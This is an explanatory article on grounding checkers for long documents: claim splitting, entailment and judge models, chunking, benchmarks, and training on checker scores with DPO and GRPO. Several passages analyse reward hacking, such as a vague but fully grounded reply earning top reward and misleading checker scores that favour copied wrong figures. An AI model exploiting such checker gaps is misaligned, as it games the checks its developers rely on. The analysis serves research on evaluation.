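# Checking model outputs against long documents, and training on the result

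## What a grounding check is and how it enters training

A grounding check is a test of whether a document supports what a language model has written about it. A user gives the model a contract or a whole novel and asks for a summary or an answer to a question. A checker, which may be a second model or an ordinary program, then compares each statement in the model's response with the document. Researchers built these checks to measure how often models make things up. Developers now also train models on the results, so the checker's judgments, including the mistaken ones, affect what later models write.

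The *supplied context* is the document or documents in the model's prompt. A *claim* is a single statement in the answer, in many systems a sentence. The context supports a claim if a person who had read only that context would accept the claim as stated there or as following from it. Paraphrases and fair inferences therefore count as supported. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied the same standard to machine-written news summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. The *grounding score* is the number a check gives an answer, usually the share of its claims that the checker finds supported. Many papers call support by the context "faithfulness" and unsupported content "hallucination", though other researchers use "hallucination" for anything false about the world.

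### What grounding leaves out

A claim is grounded if the source supports it, whether or not it is true. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), by Bao, Li and colleagues, a passage contains the words "water has a smell" and the model writes that water is odorless, which is true but ungrounded. Conversely, if a company's annual report misprints its revenue, an answer that repeats the misprint is grounded. In *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks define hallucination, Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish faithfulness from factuality by the evidence used to judge each. Faithfulness is judged against the source, and factuality against what people know about the world at a given time.

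Researchers disagree about whether a true addition should count as an error. One of the articles that Maynez and colleagues used, about Zac Goldsmith's run for mayor of London, never gives the year of the election. The journalist's own summary and one model's summary both correctly added "2016". Maynez and colleagues argued for accepting such additions where they make a better summary. But when their annotators read 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries of each, over 90% of the outside additions they found were wrong. That figure describes the models of 2020 and is probably weak evidence about current ones. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, a public test from Google, take the strict side. They don't allow the model to draw on outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document. The strict rule is practical for training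 because the checker needs only the document, but it lowers the score of a model that corrects the misprinted revenue from memory.

Models seem to follow a false source almost as faithfully as a true one, at least when the source is short. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned small sets of structured facts into sentences, and falsifying the facts lowered their faithfulness scores by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The drop was 0.18 points with a second judge model, which the researchers trusted less. Neither figure comes from long documents.

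Maynez and colleagues divide unsupported claims into two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent what the document contains, as when one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" although the article names him as a likely candidate. Extrinsic hallucinations add material that isn't in the document, such as the first name "Nigel" for Goldsmith. Belikova and Rykov classify claims slightly differently, by whether the evidence supports them, contradicts them or leaves them undetermined. Most grounding scores count contradictions and baseless additions alike as unsupported. The distinction still matters for checking, because a single passage is enough to expose a contradiction, but the checker has to rule out support anywhere in the document to establish that a claim goes beyond it.

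A grounding score also does not measure completeness. Suppose a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." Jacovi and colleagues give this as an example of a reply that is fully grounded but useless, and their benchmark has a separate test to disqualify such replies. Checking completeness means working from the document to the answer instead of the reverse. In *LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a judge model goes through the context in pieces of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), extracts whatever bears on the question, and then looks for what the answer omits. *LongReward* scores completeness and faithfulness separately.

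The gap between grounding and completeness is hard to measure, because nobody has a full list of what an answer about a novel should contain. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, avoided this problem by using Formula 1 timing data, from which a program can list the relevant facts about a pit stop. On the Portuguese questions, grok-4.3 had the largest share of supported claims of any general-purpose model, 0.89, but covered only 0.46 of the facts that mattered. Claude-sonnet-4-6 scored 0.82 for supported claims and 0.84 for coverage. When Santillana told five models to state every fact they could support, their average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

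### Why long documents need a check

A program can check a model's answer to an arithmetic problem by comparing it with the right one, but a 300-page report has no single right summary. The traditional workaround was to count the words a summary shares with one written by a person, which tracks grounding poorly. In the Goldsmith example, one system's summary said that an invented "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, and it scored 45.7 out of 100 for word overlap. Another system's summary named the right man and the right election, and its only error was calling him a former candidate, yet it scored only slightly higher, at 50.0.

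People can do better, but they are slow. Labellers for OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) took over 12 hours on average to read a book, before writing anything. For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues considered it infeasible to pay people to read whole books just to check summaries, so they hired people who had already read the books for pleasure. Checking five summaries of one book still took about 11 hours and cost $200, or $40 a summary. In *LongEval* (2023), Krishna and colleagues found that 101 of 162 papers on long-form summarization included no human evaluation.

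Checking answers by hand costs far more in training. Zhang and colleagues built a training set from 10,000 long documents and sampled ten answers to each prompt they drew from it. Using every document would mean 100,000 answers, which would cost $4 million to check at Kim and colleagues' price. Zhang and colleagues' documents were shorter than novels, so the real cost would be lower, but still too high. An automatic checker is the only affordable option at that scale, whatever its faults.

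### Three uses in training

The simplest use of a grounding check is to filter training data. A developer collects answers, runs the check, discards those with low scores and fine-tunes an existing model, or trains it further, on the rest. Filtering is needed because models write most training answers about long documents, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, those answers may contain fabricated content, which the next model learns to imitate. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same procedure for mathematics, where the filter keeps solutions whose final answer is correct. Because the model trains only on answers that pass the filter, it doesn't learn what was wrong with the discarded ones.

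Developers can also train on the bad answers by using preference pairs. The developer samples several answers to one prompt, scores them, and marks one as better than another; Zhang and colleagues pair the highest-scoring of their ten with the lowest. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, then trains the model on the pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from an existing reinforcement learning objective, which is to maximize the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. This *KL penalty* is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one model's probabilities for possible answers differ from another's. A coefficient β sets the penalty's weight.

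The derivation is short. Under that goal, the ideal model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the logarithm of new probability over old, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. In a comparison of two answers the constant cancels, so the model's own probabilities can stand in for a reward model. The quantity that training minimizes, averaged over the pairs, is

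$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, training makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, relative to the starting model, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. The formula contains only the ranking. A pair with grounding scores of 1.0 and 0.9 has the same standing as a pair with 1.0 and 0.2.

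In reinforcement learning, the score becomes the reward, and the model keeps writing new answers as training changes it. Shao and colleagues introduced the most common method in this field, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. Shao and colleagues used groups of 64 in their mathematics experiments, and *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used groups of eight in its grounding experiments. The checker scores every answer, and GRPO turns each score into an *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

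GRPO can also include a KL penalty, and both of those teams gave it a weight of 0.04. Rafailov and colleagues explain that a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and that the penalty keeps the trained model from drifting away from such text or collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. But practice has moved away from the penalty. Hugging Face's widely used training library sets it to zero by default, and the library's manual, *GRPO Trainer*, describes leaving it out as common. The studies the manual cites for this are about reasoning problems, where a program can often verify the final answer, so they are weaker evidence for grounding, where the reward comes from a checker that makes mistakes.

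### A worked example

The user asks why revenue fell, and a model replies with five claims. The annual report supports four of them but doesn't mention the fifth, a strike at a supplier. If the score is the share of claims that are supported, the answer gets 4/5, or 0.8. Pham and colleagues start from this reward. Jacovi and colleagues use an all-or-nothing rule, which gives the answer 0 because one ungrounded claim fails the whole answer, though sentences that need no grounding are exempt. The one-line reply about "challenges in Q3" scores 1.0 under either rule.

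Scoring an answer by its share of supported claims lets padding hide errors. Adding five supported claims to the five-claim answer raises its score from 0.8 to 0.9, even though the imaginary strike is still there. An all-or-nothing rule makes it harder for long answers to pass. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being supported, an answer with five claims would pass 59% of the time and an answer with twenty only 12%. A similar effect appears in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a comparison of memory systems for AI agents. The share of supported claims varied little between systems, from 89.6% to 93.3%, and the gains in fully grounded answers came partly from differences in how much the systems wrote.

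Suppose the model writes four answers to the question, with share scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The average is 0.8, so the differences are 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. Their squares sum to 0.08. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.141. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This follows the convention in *expo* (2026), which divides the sum of squares by the group size. Dividing by one less than the group size would give 1.22 instead of 1.41. The table also includes the all-or-nothing rule for comparison.

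| Answer | Share score | Advantage | All-or-nothing score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.73 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 0.6 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, B and D both score 0, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. If answer A had also contained one unsupported claim, all four answers would have scored 0, every advantage would have been 0, and the prompt would have provided no training signal apart from any KL penalty.

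Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 0.82, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.78 produce the same advantages as the scores in the example, so when the answers are about equally good, a small error by the checker can decide which ones training reinforces. Hugging Face makes the division optional, and without it the advantages in the example are 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2.

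GRPO in its usual form gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so the three supported claims in answer D become less likely along with the two unsupported ones. The calculation also doesn't depend on how much information an answer contains. If answer A is the one-line reply about "challenges", it still gets the full 1.41, and training pushes the model towards writing more answers like it. This is a simple case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

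## How a claim is checked against a long document

A grounding check has four steps. A program splits the answer into claims, searches the document for passages that bear on each claim, decides whether those passages support it, and combines the verdicts into a score. The revenue example started with the verdicts already made (four claims supported, one not), but producing them is the hard part. A reader can't tell from the final score whether a mistake was made by the checker or by the model that wrote the answer.

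### Splitting the answer

Treating each sentence as one claim takes the least computation, but a sentence can be partly right. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small checking model of the same name, gives an example in which a model summarized an interview about airlines. The model wrote that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. The expert in the transcript accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labor. The sentence contains four separate facts, and the transcript supports all of them except that experts disagree about weather. A checker that treats the sentence as one unit may well miss that error. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for answering questions about financial documents, splits text for the same reason, since an unsupported figure can go unnoticed in an otherwise sound account.

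Many systems therefore have a language model rewrite each sentence as a list of "atomic" claims, each stating one fact. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs the model to split a conjunction whenever its parts could get different verdicts, and to keep dates, quantities and negations. If the model drops a "not" or a "may", the checker tests a claim that isn't in the answer. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) withholds the document from the splitting model, so that the document's wording can't influence how the model phrases the claims. Each claim also has to make sense alone, since nobody can check "it fell by 8% that year" without knowing what fell and when. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) presents a model that, in one pass per sentence, reads the neighbouring sentences, decides whether there is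 anything to check, and writes claims that make sense alone.

Language models make few mistakes when extracting claims from an answer. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 answers they came from. One claim misstated its answer, 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense, and three claims in the answers had not been extracted.

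It is less clear that splitting sentences into facts improves the verdicts. *MiniCheck* tested eight checkers with and without splitting. Most sentences contained two to four facts, so splitting required roughly two to four times as many checks. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points, and the best MiniCheck model's fell by 1.4. Rewriting sentences to stand alone helped none of the eight. The paper advises against splitting until it brings a clear gain. In training, splitting also changes what counts as one claim. The airline sentence scores 0 out of 1 if sentences are the claims, and 3 out of 4 if facts are. A reward based on the share of supported claims therefore drops much less for the same error when sentences are split into facts.

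In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) suggest that such results are mixed because splitting a claim helps only when each piece comes with its own evidence. They gave a language model rumours from Twitter and news articles, and had it judge whether each rumour was true. Without splitting, the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both misses and false alarms, was 0.564. They then supplied the pieces of each rumour and human verdicts on those pieces. Repeating all the evidence after every piece gave 0.587, a small gain that may be due to chance. Giving each piece only the sentences that people had picked out for it gave 0.627.

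The human verdicts also mattered. Without verdicts on the pieces, matched evidence gave 0.549, slightly worse than no splitting. With the model's own verdicts, matched evidence gave 0.596 and repeated evidence only 0.434. The experiment supports matching passages to claims more than it supports splitting itself, since in an ordinary check nobody picks out the right sentences in advance.

### Deciding whether a passage supports a claim

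Entailment models are the oldest checkers still in use. An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. A grounding check needs almost exactly this estimate, with the document as premise and a claim as hypothesis. Yet one early attempt reached only 52% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the problem to a mismatch in length. Most training data for entailment models consist of pairs of single sentences, and the models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. They could fail on much shorter documents too. In one example, the document had four sentences and the third sentence of the summary had no support, but a model that read everything at once gave a probability of 0.91 that the document implied the whole summary.

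The SummaC method compares every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. For the same example, the entailment probabilities are:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
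| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Each summary sentence keeps its highest value, on the assumption that one supporting sentence in the document is enough. The summary's score is the average of these values, 0.67, and the unsupported sentence is now easy to identify.

Taking the maximum relies heavily on a single score, and entailment models sometimes give a high score to an irrelevant sentence. Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version that sorts all the scores in a column into 50 bins and learns how much weight to give each bin. AlignScore, a checker from 2023, keeps the maximum but compares each claim with passages of about 350 words instead of single sentences. Its training set has 4.7 million examples from several tasks, including question answering and fact verification.

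Entailment models still did poorly on claims that need several sentences of evidence. *MiniCheck* attributed this to their training data and created new data, mostly with GPT-4. One set started from about 400 claims on Wikipedia. A model split each claim into facts, and GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact, so that the fact follows from both together but not from either alone. GPT-4 then wrote a short document containing all the sentences, which gives a supported example. For an unsupported example, it wrote the document again without one of the sentences.

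One claim put the capacity of a stadium in Tijuana at 3,000. The supporting document gave an old capacity of 1,500 and mentioned a renovation that had doubled it. The other document was otherwise very similar but omitted the renovation, so a model has to do the arithmetic to tell which one supports the claim. The team discarded 53% of the shortened documents because they still supported their claims without the removed sentence.

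To build the second set, the team cut about 300 real news articles into three parts each. GPT-4 summarized each part in a sentence. The team then deleted the sentences of that part one at a time and checked which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. They also tested each summary sentence against the other two parts of the article, which might support it indirectly. The two sets contained 14,000 examples in total, and the team added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment dataset.

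Three of the researchers went through 80 synthetic examples and settled on the right answers, which the automatic labels matched about 79% of the time. Individual researchers matched them 85% to 88% of the time, so part of the error reflects cases that are hard for anyone. The synthetic data still improved the best MiniCheck model, which lost 14.8 percentage points of accuracy without them.

A prompted judge needs no training of this kind. The developer gives a general language model the document, the claim and a definition of support. The judge in *EvoTrustRAG* reads the complete context, labels the claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough information, and quotes the passages it relied on. Changing the definition means editing a paragraph of instructions, whereas a small checker would need new training data. The price of that flexibility is the cost of running a large model. The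 *MiniCheck* team priced about 13,000 checks in 2024:

| Checker | Size (parameters) | Examples it trained on | Text it read at once | Cost of 13,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 60 million | 371,000 | a paragraph | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | about 350 words | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck (largest) | 770 million | 35,000 | about 500 words | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 as judge | undisclosed | none for this task | the whole document | $107 |

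Splitting the claims first raised the GPT-4 bill to $212. On accuracy the largest MiniCheck model and GPT-4 were close.

### Checkers that mark the unsupported words

The newest checkers read the document and the whole answer and mark the unsupported words, with no separate splitting step. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one with GRPO in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, using RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people have marked the unsupported parts. The checker reasons in writing and then lists the passages it considers unsupported. Its reward is the F1 overlap between that list and the human marks, or 1 if there is nothing to mark and the list is empty. In one test case, a model had written an article about a restaurant from its listing and had added "catering services", which are not among the listing's attributes. The checker caught the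 addition only after training.

Under this reward, an empty list gets the full 1 on a clean answer, but on a faulty answer the checker must locate the error precisely to get close to 1. A checker trained with plain GRPO therefore marks less and less. Reducing the reward for correct empty lists would not help, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the change. Su and colleagues instead halved the advantages for clean answers after the division. The checker then found 51.2% of the human-marked text, up from 47.3%, but raised slightly more false alarms.

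With that correction, their 7-billion-parameter checker averaged an F1 score of 55.9 out of 100 across three kinds of text. The same model scored 50.1 when they fine-tuned it on the same labels to list the passages without reasoning first. A 14-billion-parameter version reached 58.3. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, working from a prompt, scored 51.2 and 42.2. Both OpenAI models are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a small trained checker would beat the best current judges.

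*RLSeek* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning of checkers like this one. When a checker's list had no overlap with the human marks, its reasoning was about 20 percentage points more likely to contain no quotation from the source. *RLSeek* therefore requires a quotation at every step. If a step lacks one, the checker loses 0.5 of its reward. Otherwise the penalty is the average share of each quotation that doesn't match a continuous stretch of the source.

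RLSeek scored 57.5 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.1 with a 14-billion-parameter model, against 56.1 and 58.3 for Su and colleagues' method. Much of the gain came from the penalty. When Huang and colleagues kept the instruction to quote but dropped the penalty, the smaller model scored 54.9, and only about 55% of what it put in quotation marks matched the source. Simply prompting o3 and GPT-5 to quote raised their scores by about one point each.

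The penalty checks that a quotation is genuine but not that it is relevant. Huang and colleagues argue that irrelevant quotations earn the checker little, because most of the reward still depends on marking the right words, and the quotations stayed relevant in their runs. The larger concern is how much unsupported text these checkers miss. Even the 14-billion-parameter RLSeek found only 56.5% of what people had marked.

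A check can also run before the answer is finished. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a small entailment model on incomplete sentences. A fragment counts as supported if some sensible completion of it would be supported. For example, when a summarizing model is about to write the wrong first name for a goalkeeper, the checker gives that continuation a low score and the system steers the model towards another word.

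### Fitting a long document into the check

None of the small checkers in the table can read a 300-page report at once. One solution is to cut the document into chunks and compare the claim with each. *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (Lattimer, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called SCALE, which uses chunks of 512 tokens. SCALE asks a language model whether each chunk implies the claim, and scores the chunk by the model's probability of answering "Yes" rather than "No". The claim's final score is the highest score from any chunk.

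Splitting a document into large chunks reduces the computing needed to check a summary. The television scripts in the tests averaged 309 lines and 6,073 tokens, with summaries of about four sentences. Comparing every line with every summary sentence, as SummaC does, takes 1,236 runs of the model per script, while splitting the script into 12 chunks takes 48. Large chunks also keep neighbouring lines together, which helps with claims that no single line supports. In these tests, accuracy rose with chunk size up to about 1,000 tokens.

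SCALE can also search for the line a verdict is based on. It cuts the script in half, scores both halves, keeps the higher-scoring one and repeats, so finding one line among 309 takes about 18 runs. The most accurate version of SCALE found a relevant line 47% of the time, compared with 41% for the better of two earlier methods.

The drawback of chunking is that longer documents require more computation and create more chances for error. Under the maximum rule, a single mistaken "Yes" passes an unsupported claim. If a checker wrongly accepts such a claim against 1% of chunks, and these mistakes are independent, the claim passes 11% of the time with 12 chunks and 98% of the time with 400 chunks, roughly a 300-page report. Real mistakes are not independent, so the true rates are probably lower, but they still rise with the number of chunks.

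Retrieval limits the number of comparisons. In the version that Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used, a program turns every sentence of the document and the answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each answer sentence it picks the $K$ document sentences with the most similar embeddings and adds the $w$ sentences on either side of each, which makes $K$ snippets. The scores are then

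$$\text{score}(s_j) = \max_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} M\left(s_j, d_{j,k}^{(w)}\right), \qquad \text{score}(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{score}(s_j)$$

where $s_j$ is one of the $m$ sentences in the answer $S$, $d_{j,k}^{(w)}$ is its $k$-th snippet, and $M$ is any checker that scores a sentence against a passage. A sentence's score is thus the maximum over its snippets, and the answer's score is the average over its sentences. This is the SummaC calculation again, with a handful of snippets in place of the whole document. The number of checks per sentence stays at $K$ however long the document is.

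A checker's settings can affect its score as much as the answer being checked does. AlignScore gave a set of summaries of court judgments an average of 0.36 with $w=0$ and 0.64 with $w=2$, while SummaC's average for the same summaries rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels for these summaries, so there is no way to tell which AlignScore average is closer to the truth. A developer who keeps only answers above a fixed score would get very different training data from the two settings.

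The remaining option is to have a judge with a large enough context window read the whole document. Nothing can then be missed in retrieval, but checking 20 claims one at a time against a 200,000-token report means reading 4 million tokens. Putting all the claims into one request avoids most of that. *MiniCheck* reports that having GPT-4 judge every sentence of a summary at once cut the cost from $16.70 to $6.72 and hardly changed accuracy, although the documents averaged only about 900 words. A system can also store its processing of the document and reuse it for each claim, much as Harary and colleagues do for each new word of a sentence. These savings make whole-document checks affordable, but judges still tend to become less accurate as documents get longer.

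### When no single passage is enough

Suppose clause 3 of a lease sets the rent at $12,000 and clause 41 raises it by 5% in year two. A model answers that the rent in year two is $12,600, which is correct, since 12,000 × 1.05 = 12,600. Even if retrieval returns both clauses, the checker compares the claim with each one separately. Clause 3 contains a different figure, and clause 41 contains a percentage but no rent. Neither supports the claim on its own, so both scores are low, their maximum is also low, and the checker raises a false alarm.

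The same rule can let a wrong answer through. If another model answers that the rent in year two is $12,000, clause 3 alone seems to support this. Clause 41 shows that the answer is wrong, but a low score from clause 41 doesn't affect the maximum. The scores in the table are made up but plausible. Each answer also contains two correct claims about other matters, with scores of 0.95 and 0.97.

| Claimed rent in year two | Score against clause 3 | Score against clause 41 | Maximum | Score of the whole answer |
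|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,600 (correct) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| $12,000 (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

A developer who used these scores to build a preference pair from the two answers would label the wrong one as preferred. If the scores were used as a reward, they would push a model towards copying figures from single clauses rather than working anything out.

The effect of one false alarm depends on how the system combines the claims. Averaging lowers the correct answer's score by about a quarter. *EvoTrustRAG* and *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* use the all-or-nothing rule, so the false alarm would make the whole answer fail. Akhter and colleagues found that a cautious "unverified" on part of a rumour did less harm to the final verdict than a confident mistake, but a grounding score that counts "not enough information"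 as unsupported removes this advantage because it treats the two alike.

Most of the obvious fixes don't solve this problem. A wider window would have to span 37 clauses. Splitting the claim doesn't help, because it already states a single fact. The two facts behind it, the base rent and the increase, are not in the answer, and a model that splits the answer without seeing the lease can't supply them. MiniCheck's training data teach this kind of arithmetic, as in the stadium example, but always within one short document. *MiniCheck* states the assumption that a single document is enough to verify any supported claim. The team could have joined several documents before checking, but found no need to in the datasets they studied.

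Joining the snippets, so that the checker reads all $K$ together and gives one verdict, is probably the most practical repair for a system that already retrieves. The checker can then use both clauses, but only if the retriever finds them, and a clause that raises "the sum payable under clause 3" may share hardly a word with a claim about $12,600. A judge that reads the whole lease doesn't depend on the retriever, though it still has to account for clause 41 changing clause 3.

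It is hard to say how often this problem arises in real documents. Mujahid and colleagues sorted summary sentences by how closely they resembled the source as a whole, assuming that those with the closest resemblance, the broad sentences, draw on evidence from many places. In court judgments and science fiction stories, the checkers tended to give broader sentences lower scores. The maximum rule would produce this pattern if the sentences were correct, but broad sentences may also contain more real errors, and only human labels could separate the two explanations.

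## How well checkers agree with human labels

The standard test of a checker uses answers that models have already written. People label each claim, or each whole answer, as supported or unsupported, and researchers count how often the checker agrees with the labels. Once the labels exist, anyone can score a new checker within hours, which is probably why most evidence about checkers comes from these tests.

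These tests measure agreement on a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers a model writes. In a hypothetical example, a checker misses 10% of wrong figures and 80% of details that a model has added from memory. If wrong figures make up four-fifths of the errors in the test, the checker passes 24% of all errors. Training against the checker removes most of the wrong figures, until they make up only one-fifth of the remaining errors. The checker then passes 66% of those errors. A poor result on a fixed set is therefore a reason not to train on the checker's verdicts, but a good one is only weak evidence of what a model will write after being rewarded for passing.

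Researchers mostly report *balanced accuracy*, the average of two shares: the supported claims that the checker accepts and the unsupported claims that it rejects.

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - \text{false-alarm rate}) + (1 - \text{false-pass rate})\right]$$

A checker that accepts every claim scores 50% on this measure, but its plain accuracy would be 87% if 13% of the claims were unsupported. Some papers instead use macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the supported and unsupported classes.

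### Eleven datasets in one test

Checkers are usually tested on LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* assembled from ten existing datasets. Every item has a document, a claim and a human label. Two of the datasets contain news summaries by older summarization systems, and two contain language models' summaries of interviews and meetings. Most of the others consist of sentences that language models and search engines wrote in reply to questions. One has claims from Wikipedia with the sources they cite. The errors in the claims are ones that models or Wikipedia's editors really made, not ones planted for the test. For some of the question-answering data, though, researchers found the documents only after the model had answered, so the claims were not attempts to report what those documents say. A checker's score on that data still shows whether it can compare a claim with a text.

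LLM-AggreFact's maintainers have since added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, according to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Su and colleagues trained their checker on this dataset. RAGTruth is easier than most of the others and raises the average by about a point, so the table also gives averages over the original ten. The 2025 result comes from *HalluGuard*, which tested the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, and the 2026 result comes from *GauntletScore*.

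| Checker | Year | Lowest dataset (ExpertQA) | Highest dataset (REVEAL) | Average of original ten | Average of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | 2024 | 59.0% | 86.2% | 74.7% | – |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 59.2% | 87.8% | 75.3% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 60.2% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 60.0% | 90.6% | 78.7% | 79.5% |

*GauntletScore* says its result matches the best published checkers, based on the public leaderboard as of November 15, 2026. The best average on the original ten datasets has therefore risen by only about three and a half points since GPT-4's in 2024. A checker at 79.5% would still pass about one unsupported claim in five if its errors were split evenly between passing unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones.

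Each checker's scores vary much more across datasets than they differ from the other checkers' scores. All four checkers score within about a point of 60% on ExpertQA, where 50% is chance, and between 86% and 91% on REVEAL. A checker's average is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a particular kind of document. Oddly, ExpertQA scores have hardly moved while language models have improved so much at nearly everything else. One possible reason is that its labels are wrong.

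### Cases chosen because checkers disagree

*FaithBench* reports much lower scores. Twelve checkers, including GPT-4o and three versions of MiniCheck, had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58% on its summaries. These scores depend heavily on how the researchers chose the cases, so they don't by themselves show that automatic checking hardly works.

Bao and colleagues wanted their annotators to work on difficult material. They ran five checkers over summaries by ten models and called a summary "challenging" if the checkers disagreed about it. They kept the passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging, then removed noisy passages, which left 66 passages and 660 summaries. Some passages came from a set designed to trick models, for example by merging facts about two people in the same profession.

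This procedure limits how high the checkers used in it can score. If five checkers disagree about a summary, at least one is wrong, so their average accuracy on such cases can't exceed 80%, or 60% when they split three to two. The cases were also hard for checkers not used in the selection, such as MiniCheck, which scored between 50% and 55%.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tests the same checkers on several datasets, which gives some idea of how much accuracy depends on the dataset. With the same prompt throughout, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 80% on older news summaries, 85% on RAGTruth's summaries and 82% on summaries of meetings, but 62.5% on FaithBench.

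Even that figure was higher than the 56.3% in *FaithBench* for the same model with much the same prompt. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that any annotator assigned to any part of it, and counted "questionable" passages as hallucinations. Tamber and colleagues used the majority's label and left out the borderline summaries. They also used a slightly larger version of the set, with 75 articles, so the labelling rule may not explain the whole difference.

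FaithBench's scores therefore don't estimate how often a checker fails in ordinary use, and Bao and colleagues warn against reading them that way. The scores may be more relevant to training. A model trained against a checker soon stops making the errors the checker easily catches, and its remaining errors probably resemble those in FaithBench more than those in a random sample of summaries.

### The judges in FACTS Grounding

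LLM-AggreFact tests verdicts on single claims, while filters and rewards often act on whole answers. In FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, December 2024), judges evaluate whole answers. Its 1,719 prompts each include a document of up to 32,000 tokens, though the average is only 2,500.

Three judge models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score each answer in two stages. In one, they decide whether the answer deals with the user's request at all, and it fails only if all three reject it. In the other, each judge decides whether every claim that needs support has it. An answer counts as accurate for a judge if it passes both stages, and the final score is the average over the judges. Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because models tend to favour their own writing. They found that models rated their own answers about 3% higher than other models' answers.

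The stage that screens out evasive replies appears to be very lenient. In a test on 450 labelled answers, the three judges missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the replies that should have failed. Jacovi and colleagues don't state which class these rates refer to, but if they referred to good answers, the judges would have rejected most of them, whereas screening lowered the leaderboard scores by only 1% to 5%. Since all three judges must agree to reject a reply, the stage can catch at most 19% of the replies that should fail, the share caught by the most lenient judge. A reply like the one about "challenges in Q3" might well get through.

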